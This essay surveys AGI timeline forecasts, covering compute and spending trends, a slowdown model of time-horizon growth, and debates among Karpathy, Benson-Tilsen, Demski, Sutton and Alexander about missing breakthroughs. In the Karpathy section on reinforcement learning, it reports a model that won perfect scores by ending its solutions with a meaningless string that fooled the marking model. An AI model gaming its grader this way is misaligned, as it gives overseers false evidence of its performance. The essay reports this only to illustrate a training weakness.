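David Schneider-Joseph found a different flaw, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's forecast relied on an estimate that the algorithms of 2020 trailed the brain by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, which she based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet even at Cotra's slow rate of 30% a year, algorithms improve about 190-fold in twenty years, which is more than two orders of magnitude, so an estimate that stays the same throughout can't be tracking how good they are.

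That criticism affects the size of the gap as well as how fast developers close it, so correcting the growth rate doesn't make Biological Anchors a reliable forecast for the early 2030s. The lifetime anchor already looks too low, because at 10.7-fold growth developers passed it around the start of 2025 without producing AGI. Cotra had partly anticipated this and gave that anchor only 5% weight. Alexander thinks the remaining anchors match how far AI still seems to have to go, but this is a subjective impression, and an error of a few orders of magnitude would be hard to notice.

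If growth continued at 10.7-fold a year, by 2034 developers would reach the anchors to which Cotra gave 80% of her weight. Only the evolution anchor and the 10% she reserved for even larger requirements would still support a date after 2036.

### Lead times, chips and power

There are good reasons to expect compute growth to slow. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that larger projects take longer to build, which also slows investment. Investors who won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once are likely to fund perhaps a tenfold step, wait until the resulting model earns money, and then decide whether to fund the next.

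Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Building a new data centre takes one to two years, and building a very large one, or a power plant to supply it, takes two to three. Once a single laboratory's compute costs around $300 billion, chipmakers probably have to build new leading-edge factories, which takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year, a pace that would take it to a trillion dollars around 2030. Because the delays add up, Epoch AI expected it to reach that level closer to 2035.

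Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be half this size. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors might also find ways to judge a model's value before customers use it.

So far the largest developers have sped up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Construction hasn't fallen behind either. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Hyperion, a Meta data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, projects that the site will reach the capacity of 3.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest data centre now operating. Companies build such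 sites in phases, so the two dates may not refer to the same stage, but they don't suggest that waits are getting longer.

Across the industry, growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, was one limit on chip output in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

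Leading developers can grow faster than the industry only by taking a larger share of its chips, and they can't do that forever. Epoch AI also thinks training a single model for much more than nine months isn't worthwhile, and on current trends frontier runs will get that long around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers can compensate by using more chips at once or by moving chips to training from other work, but in 2025 Epoch AI expected this reallocation to sustain fivefold growth for only another year or two.

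Serving customers also takes chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the world's AI chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. As serving customers becomes more profitable, a company gives up more profit when it uses chips for training or experiments instead.

### When spending stops multiplying

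Money will probably be a harder limit than construction. The largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the expected total for the year at nearly $700 billion, and Epoch AI projects more than $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that in the third quarter of 2026 this spending would overtake the cash those companies earn from their operations. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from shareholders.

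Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, and demand still exceeds supply. But investors distinguish between developers. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending had weakened demand for its shares, while Anthropic had been more disciplined.

Current growth rates can't continue into the 2030s, however willing investors are. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, and its spending is quadrupling each year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Three more years of that growth would take its spending to about $2.6 trillion a year, more than twice what the big cloud companies together expect to spend in 2027. AI would have to generate extraordinary sums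 by then to justify that spending.

If spending levelled off, compute would still grow at the pace of chip improvement, which Epoch AI puts at 49% a year since 2023. Growth in the world's total computing capacity would slow gradually, since most chips are new. If companies had been buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year and then froze their budgets, total capacity would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, before settling towards 1.5-fold. Epoch AI expects current trends to last through 2030, so a forecaster could reasonably expect the slower pace soon afterwards.

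Investors could also withdraw suddenly. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, one participant guesses that this would delay AGI by only a year or two, because a rich survivor such as Google could hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply. Another replies that without investment in chip factories, the amount of new compute each year would stay roughly constant. The length of the delay depends on whether AGI needs much more compute than developers already have, since buying existing data centres wouldn't make up for unbuilt chip factories.

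### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated the effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They started from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which showed the time horizon at 50% reliability on software tasks doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute spent on research and development also grew steadily over that period.

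In their model, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

yearly change in A ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

Here E is experiment compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. If A grows too slowly, this ratio rises and progress speeds up, and if A grows too fast, the ratio falls and progress slows down. It settles where the top and bottom grow equally fast:

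growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

A further quantity, γ, is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Effective compute grows through both C and A, so

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute, C and E grow at the same rate g, and

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

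Both Y and compute grew at steady rates, so γ must have been constant over the period. If γ stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. When g halves, the time horizon therefore doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven. Halving g also slows algorithmic progress, because laboratories can run fewer experiments than they would have on the old trend.

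The three researchers tested whether γ stays constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but use nearly the same methods, so if γ is constant, a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after the researchers corrected for the larger models having trained on too little data for their size. However, the lines bent slightly at the top, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They don't regard the evidence as decisive.

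The slope, about 0.45, can also be used to estimate algorithmic progress. For the time horizon to double every seven months, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute grows roughly fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for algorithms. This agrees with earlier estimates, but the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

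To turn the model into a forecast, the researchers used OpenAI's spending plans as reported in September 2025, which follow the old trend until about 2028 and then slow. In this forecast, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers reach the easier ones while compute is still growing fast. When the researchers let γ decline as compute grows, to allow for the slight bend in their data, the delay for week-long tasks lengthened from two years to seven.

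The most disputed part of the model is that its equation for algorithms omits research labour, so the forecast is valid only until a software-only intelligence explosion begins. Adding human researchers changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing by an estimated 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI systems made the effective number of researchers grow tenfold a year, the same formula would give slightly faster progress after compute growth fell from 4× to 2× a year than before. It isn't clear that labour can make up for scarce compute to that extent, and the formula may not hold so far from the data it is based on.

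Evidence from China is mixed on whether better algorithms can make up for limited compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. So a laboratory short of compute found large algorithmic gains. But Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale, so a company with little compute would have gained less from them and perhaps been less likely to discover them.

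The steady trend the model relies on may also have changed already. By early 2026, a participant in the Astral Codex Ten discussion put the doubling time for time horizons at about five months. If they are now growing faster without a matching rise in compute growth, either the returns to compute are increasing or something else is driving progress. The researchers note that with increasing returns, the delays they project would be upper limits.

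### Whether a slowdown could add ten years

If spending stops growing and training compute rises only as fast as chips improve, compute grows 1.49× a year instead of 5×, which is about a quarter of the old growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as in the slowdown model, it falls from 3.5× to about 1.36× a year, and effective compute grows about 2× a year.

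Applying this to Cotra's anchors shows when the slowdown would have to come. All three columns below use the measured 10.7-fold growth from 2020. Growth drops to twofold at the start of 2030 in the second column and at the start of 2027 in the third.

| Anchor | No slowdown | Slowdown from 2030 | Slowdown from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 2029 | 2029 | 2033 |
| Genome | 2030 | 2030 | 2036 |
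| Neural network, medium horizon | 2031 | 2034 | 2041 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2034 | 2042 | 2050 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2056 | 2063 |

A plausible slowdown can therefore produce a long forecast, depending on when it happens. If growth drops in 2030, about 40% of Cotra's weight falls after 2036, including the 10% she reserved for larger requirements, and the median is still 2034. If growth drops in 2027, about 70% falls after 2036. The medium-horizon anchor moves past 2036 only if fast growth ends before about late 2028.

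An abrupt stop in 2027 looks unlikely, since the big cloud companies plan to spend more that year than ever before. A gradual slowdown over 2028 and 2029 seems more realistic, as training runs reach their maximum length and the largest developers become unable to keep quadrupling their budgets. The median would then fall in the mid-2030s, close enough to the ten-year line that modest errors in the anchors could put it on either side. The growth rate also matters. Training compute has grown fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's latest figures, faster than the 3.6-fold that Crox used. If effective compute had grown 17.5-fold a year since 2020, the medium-horizon anchor would fall in 2029, before any slowdown at the end of the decade could delay it.

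All these delays also assume that algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year after spending froze, effective compute would still grow about 5.2-fold a year. Even with a freeze in 2027, developers would then reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2033 and the long-horizon anchor in 2036.

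## Unsolved research problems as a reason for a long forecast

Cotra's anchors estimate how much compute AGI would need, assuming known training methods can produce it. Many people who now give late dates doubt that assumption. They think AGI requires methods that nobody has invented yet, so their forecasts depend mostly on how many inventions are missing and how long each will take.

### Karpathy's decade

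Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, gave a well-known forecast of this kind in October 2025. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he spoke of a "decade of agents" in response to others in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents. By an agent he meant something a company could use in place of an employee or intern. He thought the agents of 2025 couldn't do this because they weren't intelligent enough, dealt poorly with anything other than text, couldn't reliably operate a computer, and didn't learn on the job.

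The last of these problems, the lack of continual learning, comes from the way language models store information. Training compresses trillions of tokens into a model's weights. The model also has a context window, the text it can see at once, which works like a short-term memory. Patel estimated that a mid-sized Llama 3 model stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each training token, while each token in the context window takes up about 320 kilobytes, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago. When a session ends, the model loses the context and starts again from the same weights. Karpathy suspects that people move the day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, and he would like models to do something similar. They could review what happened, write training examples for themselves and update a small part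 of their weights, perhaps separately for each user.

Models get worse if they train for long on their own writing. Karpathy pointed out that if you ask a model ten times for its thoughts on a chapter of a book, each answer looks fine but all ten are nearly the same. Training on them gradually removes the variety the model learned from people. Developers could push a model towards more varied output, but then it might drift into making up its own language.

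Karpathy was also scathing about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. A model might attempt a maths problem a hundred times and get the right answer three times. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including the mistaken ones. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work gets only a single mark at the end. Marking each step instead would require another language model, which the model in training learns to exploit. He described a model that suddenly got perfect scores by ending its solutions with "dhdhdhdh", which the marking model rated as certainly correct. Developers can teach the marker to reject that string, but others will always fool it. Karpathy thought training algorithms needed "three or four or five more" major updates.

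He estimated the ten years from experience rather than calculating it from this list. He said he had spent about 15 years watching people in AI make predictions, that the problems looked solvable but difficult, and that "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade". Part of that experience was his own work at OpenAI on Universe, a project to build an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because an untrained network that clicks at random almost never earns a reward to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, which can already interpret what is on the page. Universe is a good reason to distrust optimistic dates for agents, but it also shows that a problem that seems hopeless can become workable once one missing piece is available.

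Karpathy also expects roughly as much change in the next ten years as in the last ten. A few years earlier he rebuilt a 1989 network for recognising handwritten digits and tried to improve it with modern methods. Thirty-three years of better algorithms halved its error. To reduce the error further, he needed ten times as much data and much longer training. He concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together and that none dominates, which he summed up as "everything plus 20%".

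His definition of AGI is demanding: a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He regards leaving out physical work as a major concession. This definition puts his forecast at about 2035, right at the ten-year threshold.

### Whether every part has to improve

Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025), considered a decade far too long a forecast for useful agents, and slow but less unreasonable for full AGI. He rejected the idea that everything has to improve together. If developers had to keep one part of GPT-3, such as its architecture, but could use 2025 methods and budgets for everything else, they would presumably still build a far better model.

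A calculation with Karpathy's figure supports him. If data, hardware, software and algorithms each make a model 20% better in some period, and the gains multiply, the total gain is 1.2<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.07-fold. If one of the four stops improving, the total gain is 1.2<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.73-fold, and developers would need only a third more time to reach the same 2.07-fold gain. The digit experiment partly fits this, since better algorithms helped a great deal on the old data before the gains ran out.

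But this reasoning is less convincing for abilities than for the ingredients of a model, which all feed into the same overall performance. Someone who forgot each day's work overnight would be a poor employee, however brilliant they were, and AGI by definition has to do nearly all the work that people do. One missing ability could therefore delay AGI unless developers find a substitute for it.

Mowshowitz thinks continual learning has a substitute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that a model could in theory keep everything it needs in its context window, and Mowshowitz adds that developers have put remarkably little effort into better memory. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the same idea as part of the laboratories' current bet. Companies often say a new employee takes six months to become useful, so a context window that held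 six months of work might be enough.

A reader replied to Mowshowitz that a model relying on its context is like an amnesiac who has to consult a book before each decision. By contrast, someone who keeps dying at the same spot in a video game soon learns to jump without thinking, even on levels they have never seen. The reader doubts that a longer context can produce this kind of learning. That seems right for skills that depend on practice, but much office work consists of knowing who wants what and why, and good notes might be enough for that.

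Mowshowitz's larger objection was to the assumption that 2025–2035 will look like 2015–2025. Investment is much bigger now, and AI has begun to speed up AI research. Since developers probably can't keep multiplying their spending into the 2030s, this objection depends heavily on how much AI can contribute to research. He accepted one of Karpathy's arguments as evidence for longer timelines, though. Karpathy had found coding models of little use on nanochat, a small ChatGPT-like system he had just written, because their suggestions kept replacing his unusual code with the standard kind found in their online training data.

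### Benson-Tilsen and the ideas still to be found

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives a much later date than Karpathy. His *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) puts the chance of AGI at 3–10% in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% over the following 45 years, with a median of about 2075. He says these numbers are little more than guesses and that he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires. In a later note he says he still basically holds this view.

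He uses "AGI" to mean something that can affect the world the way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out and then using what it learns to build powerful things. AI could take over a lot of existing office work without meeting that definition, which probably explains some of the difference between his date and Karpathy's.

Benson-Tilsen thinks people will make AGI by combining significant ideas about intelligence, on the level of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors), search or probability. Such ideas come from a small number of exceptional thinkers and often depend on earlier ideas. This is his answer to Carl Shulman, who argues that AGI is unusually likely in any given year while compute is growing so fast, as in the earlier example of a gap spread over 15 orders of magnitude. Benson-Tilsen would accept this if developers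 were scaling up everything AGI needs. He thinks they aren't, because the supply of original thinkers has grown much more slowly than compute. Many new researchers work on variations of existing ideas, and extra people barely speed up steps that have to happen in order.

He doesn't dispute the bitter lesson, but he points out that somebody still has to invent the general methods. He says other people added the claim that computing power matters and clever algorithms don't. He also broadly agrees with Cotra that a big enough simulation of evolution would produce AGI. But he expects that if anyone tried it, nothing interesting would happen at first, and that getting it to work would take either new ideas or even more compute.

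Benson-Tilsen is wary of people who say that AI lacks only one thing, such as memory, self-play or continual learning. For example, AlphaZero's use of self-play doesn't show that researchers just need to apply it more widely, because children's play and the competition between organisms in evolution are far richer than a program playing a board game against a copy of itself. Researchers can get one version of an idea to work and still be far from the richer version that AI lacks.

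If he were modeling timelines, he would start with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for a fixed number of events to happen one after another at a steady average rate. The earlier example, in which researchers had a 10% chance each year of finding each missing idea, is similar. In that example, going from two missing ideas to three would raise the chance that AGI has not arrived after ten years from about 74% to 93%. Someone who thought one, two and three missing ideas equally likely would average the three cases and get about 67%.

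Benson-Tilsen debated the point with Abram Demski in their *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). By Benson-Tilsen's account, Demski gave roughly a 50% chance that rapidly self-improving general intelligence would exist by 2029. Demski admitted to being easily swayed, with a median forecast decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and only years away after talking to Kokotajlo.

Demski pointed out that models had gone from writing like a primary-school child in 2018 to graduate level in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped improving right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that models learn mostly from what people have written, so one might expect them to stop there. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as it stood, and offered a better one. A model trained only to predict text can at best match what people write. Training on human feedback,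 which became prominent with ChatGPT in 2022, raised that limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024 developers raised it again by training reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Since two such changes had come within a few years, Demski thought more were likely soon.

Benson-Tilsen asked why anyone should expect success on familiar tasks to extend to creative ones. In his view, a mind is powerful because it forms its own concepts. Children work out for themselves what a chair is and later attach the word to it, while language models get the concept from human text. Demski granted that the models of the time were bad at anything new. They could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook, but made basic mistakes on slightly unusual questions. When asked to prove a new theorem, they typically assumed the conclusion somewhere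 in the middle, and each new version of the proof only made the mistake harder to find.

A listener named Mateusz suggested that Demski was playing whack-a-mole, since each weakness that developers fixed would be followed by another that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that developers can keep fixing weaknesses for as long as they like, because they lose little more than time and money when an attempt at a more capable model fails. That is a good reason to think they'll eventually succeed, but we can't use it to predict when, since nobody knows how many weaknesses there are. Demski also replied that developers only need to fix the weaknesses that stop AI from taking over the research.

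### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton himself argues from the bitter lesson that something is missing. When Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), told him that people use his essay to justify scaling up language models, Sutton replied that it was an interesting question whether these models are an example of the lesson at all. He said that they use massive computation but also build in lots of human knowledge, and that they can only scale "up to the limits of the Internet". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to do much better. If so, they will surpass language models, just as other programs surpassed hand-coded chess programs.

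A system that learns from experience acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Sutton wants it to have a policy for choosing actions, a value function, a sense of its current situation, and a model of the world that predicts what its actions will lead to. The value function lets it learn before the final result. When a chess program takes an opponent's piece, its estimated chance of winning goes up, and the rise immediately reinforces the move. Sutton thinks someone building a company over ten years learns in the same way, and that learners get most of their knowledge from what they observe rather than from rewards. If he is right, Karpathy's complaint about the straw is a fair criticism of how developers train language models but not of reinforcement learning in general.

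Patel objected that developers already use reinforcement learning on language models, and that these models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics mostly involves working out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned by acting in it. Patel then asked why language models couldn't be a starting point for such learning. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and added the scalable method later, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He speculated that people become too attached to the approach they began with.

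The history of Go suggests that this may not matter for the date of AGI. AlphaGo, which drew on human games, beat the best human players before AlphaZero arrived. So a system that starts from human knowledge can pass human level before a method that does without it takes the lead. Language models could likewise reach AGI first, even if Sutton is right about which approach wins in the end.

Sutton thinks parts of the better approach already exist. He describes AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a much earlier backgammon program, with a new way of searching. The biggest gap he identifies is in generalisation, or how learning one thing affects the way a system handles others. He says researchers have no good automatic method for this and instead try different designs until one generalises well. Someone can therefore accept the lesson and still think AGI needs ideas that scaling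 won't supply, as the lesson's own author does. When Patel asked whether the lesson would hold after AGI, Sutton called it an observation about 70 years of history that needn't apply to the next 70.

### How long the next breakthrough might take

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that AGI need not be far off even if the sceptics are right that it needs a new paradigm. Scott Alexander thinks AGI will probably use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. The best-known sceptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, usually think the field went wrong with language models and the transformer. Alexander concludes that AGI may need a breakthrough about as big as the transformer, which arrived in 2017, or at worst one as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

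He then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time can be expected to last about as long again. If the last breakthrough of a given size came t<sub>0</sub> years ago, then

chance of still waiting after t more years = t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

The formula follows from assuming that we are at a random point in the gap between one breakthrough and the next. Let f be the fraction of the gap that has passed. The whole gap is t<sub>0</sub>/f years long, so more than t years remain if f is smaller than t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t). Because every value of f is equally likely, the probability of this is also t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t). For example, there is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap, in which case the remaining wait is at most a third of the time that has passed.

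The table applies the rule to the landmarks on Alexander's list.

| Last breakthrough of this size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Still waiting after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 17% |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 29% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 47% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 62% |
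| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 86% |

Alexander emphasises the three and five years in the third column. Even someone who thinks AGI needs another transformer or another deep learning should allow a 25% chance that it arrives by about 2030. This is a good answer to people who treat a missing paradigm as a reason not to worry. But the same rule gives a 47% chance that the next transformer-sized breakthrough is more than ten years away, and a 62% chance for one the size of deep learning. A long median is therefore compatible with Alexander's argument. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how big the missing breakthrough is, which can't be settled with this rule.

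If AGI needs two breakthroughs instead of one, the wait is much longer. Alexander's rule also follows from assuming that breakthroughs arrive at a steady average rate, and that all we know about the rate is that the last one came t<sub>0</sub> years ago. The chance that k of them arrive within t years is then (t/(t<sub>0</sub> + t))<sup>k</sup>. For two breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the chance within ten years is (10/19)<sup>2</sup>, or 28%, and the median wait is about 22 years. For two the size of deep learning, the median wait is about 39 years, or until 2065. Benson-Tilsen's median of 2075 falls between that date and the median for three breakthroughs of that size.

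More researchers would shorten the wait. If they find ideas twice as fast as in the past, the next ten years will bring as much progress as twenty years at the old pace. If ideas get harder to find and progress slows to half the old pace, the next ten years will bring as much as five did before. The next table shows the chance of still waiting after ten years in each case.

| Pace of discovery | One transformer | Two transformers | One deep learning | Two deep learnings |
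|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the old pace | 64% | 87% | 76% | 94% |
| Same pace | 47% | 72% | 62% | 85% |
| Twice the old pace | 31% | 52% | 44% | 69% |
| Five times the old pace | 15% | 28% | 24% | 43% |

Alexander thinks that in most fields, growth in the number of researchers roughly cancels out the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the gaps between breakthroughs stay about the same. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to do some of the work, so he expects the next breakthrough to come sooner than the rule implies. Benson-Tilsen's view points towards the upper rows of the table, particularly if AGI needs several ideas that depend on one another. A ten-year wait becomes unlikely in all four columns only when the pace reaches about five times the old one, and even then the chance of such a wait is close to even for two breakthroughs the size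 of deep learning.

The rule's forecast depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough. Each of Karpathy's major updates to training algorithms might be about as big an advance as the reasoning models. If AGI needs four of those, the rule gives a median of about ten and a half years from now, close to the decade he forecast. But the reasoning models were a year old when he made his forecast, and the same calculation would have given about five years then.

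Alexander also considers the time between inventing a method and getting full use from it. Going from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the data centres. If the delay were two years, the chance of a wait longer than ten years would rise from 47% to 53% for a transformer-sized breakthrough, and from 62% to 67% for one the size of deep learning. So the delay matters much less than the size or number of breakthroughs.

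Alexander's last argument doesn't use the rule. Language models still improve with scale, so laboratories have little reason to risk money on anything else. If scaling stopped working, he expects that laboratories would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and that progress would then continue at the old rate. In that case the nine years since the transformer are a poor guide, because for much of that time the laboratories weren't looking very hard. The reasoning models are some evidence for this, and Demski took them as a sign that laboratories can change course when existing methods give diminishing returns, but they were still language models. Nobody has yet seen a laboratory replace the whole approach in a few months, and Alexander's argument works only if one of the existing proposals is good enough.

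### What models had learned by late 2026

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within about two months of the interview. He wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% of it to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December". Karpathy still complained that they made wrong assumptions without checking them, rarely asked for clarification, and wrote a thousand lines where a hundred would do. In May 2026 Anthropic hired him to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, according to Buntz's *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (2026). By October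 he was saying that advanced agents could do in weeks what had taken some of the industry's most experienced people years, but that most professionals saw only a modest benefit, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* (2026).

This removes one of the reasons he gave for his timelines, that models couldn't handle code unlike anything already written. It also shows how unreliable a feeling about the next ten years can be, even for someone with his experience.

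Demski's complaint about proofs is also out of date. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step, so a proof that passes can't assume its conclusion unnoticed.

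The result counts less directly against Benson-Tilsen's view. He expected AI to do very impressive things on problems that mostly involve manipulating existing concepts, and said he would be more surprised if it came up on its own with new concepts that mathematicians found interesting. Proving an old conjecture is different from inventing such concepts, and a person took part in this proof. Still, it would be strange if a problem that no one had solved since 1859 needed no new concepts, so he should probably give more weight to earlier dates than he did in 2023. Sutton has less reason to change his mind, since he had already distinguished mathematics from learning about the world.

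AI models have improved more slowly at operating computers than at coding or mathematics. Patel argues that this is because reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can repeat thousands of times under identical conditions, with results that a computer can check. Developers can make a thousand copies of a coding project and have an agent work on each, but they can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout because Amazon would block them. They can build imitations of popular websites, but that takes a lot of human work.

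Models have got better at handling images and layouts but are still not reliable. In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy gave slides as an example of work much harder to automate than code. By November 2026, AI was producing technical presentations but tended to put far too much text on the slides, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026). Erdil told Patel that he expects AIs to beat any game on Steam, the main online PC game store, and to fold laundry with a robot at about human speed in 2027, which suggests he thinks they can't yet. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes trials in which AI managers ran a real café and shop, and considers the gap between such messy work and tidy tasks one of the biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

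Reinforcement learning has become far more common, but the weakness that Karpathy and Sutton saw in it remains. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, said in February 2026 that more than half of its training work now involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Its head of product for agents told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that the skills carry over to new situations only to some extent and that there are "fundamental limitations". Scale AI has an interest in saying this, because it earns money from building a separate training environment for each kind of task. But Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. It finds that the large effort to make this training useful outside easily checked tasks has had little success so far, and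 that models with very strong technical skills can still have worse judgement than an intern.

Continual learning is the clearest case of an ability that developers haven't yet supplied. When a network learns something new, it tends to overwrite what it knew before. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, more than 35 years ago. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's Amodei thought the problem was easier than it seemed, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Pathways AI found that agents still learned from their users only by saving text files and reading them back at the right moment, and that this often went wrong. For example, Claude might end an answer about fruit flies by explaining how it related to the user's job search.

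In November 2026 researchers got models to change weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In another, a model with 27 billion weights edited itself and raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% in its best attempt. That model started each session from its original weights, so it couldn't build on earlier gains, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. These experiments are a step towards the overnight learning that Karpathy described, but an employee also has to keep what they learned yesterday while learning something else today.

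## Data and sample efficiency as a limit

A new employee can pick up a task from a few examples, while a model needs enormous numbers of them. The employee is more sample-efficient, meaning they need less data to become competent at something new. If AGI requires data that nobody has, developers could fall short however much compute they have. Someone who accepts the bitter lesson could therefore still forecast a long timeline because of data. The strongest reply is that developers can use compute to generate data, so enough compute would also fix a data shortage.

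### How much more data models need than people

Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to about 210 million words. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio of tokens to words is about 50,000 at ten trillion tokens and 500,000 at a hundred trillion, so Patel's "close to a million fold" describes the top of the range.

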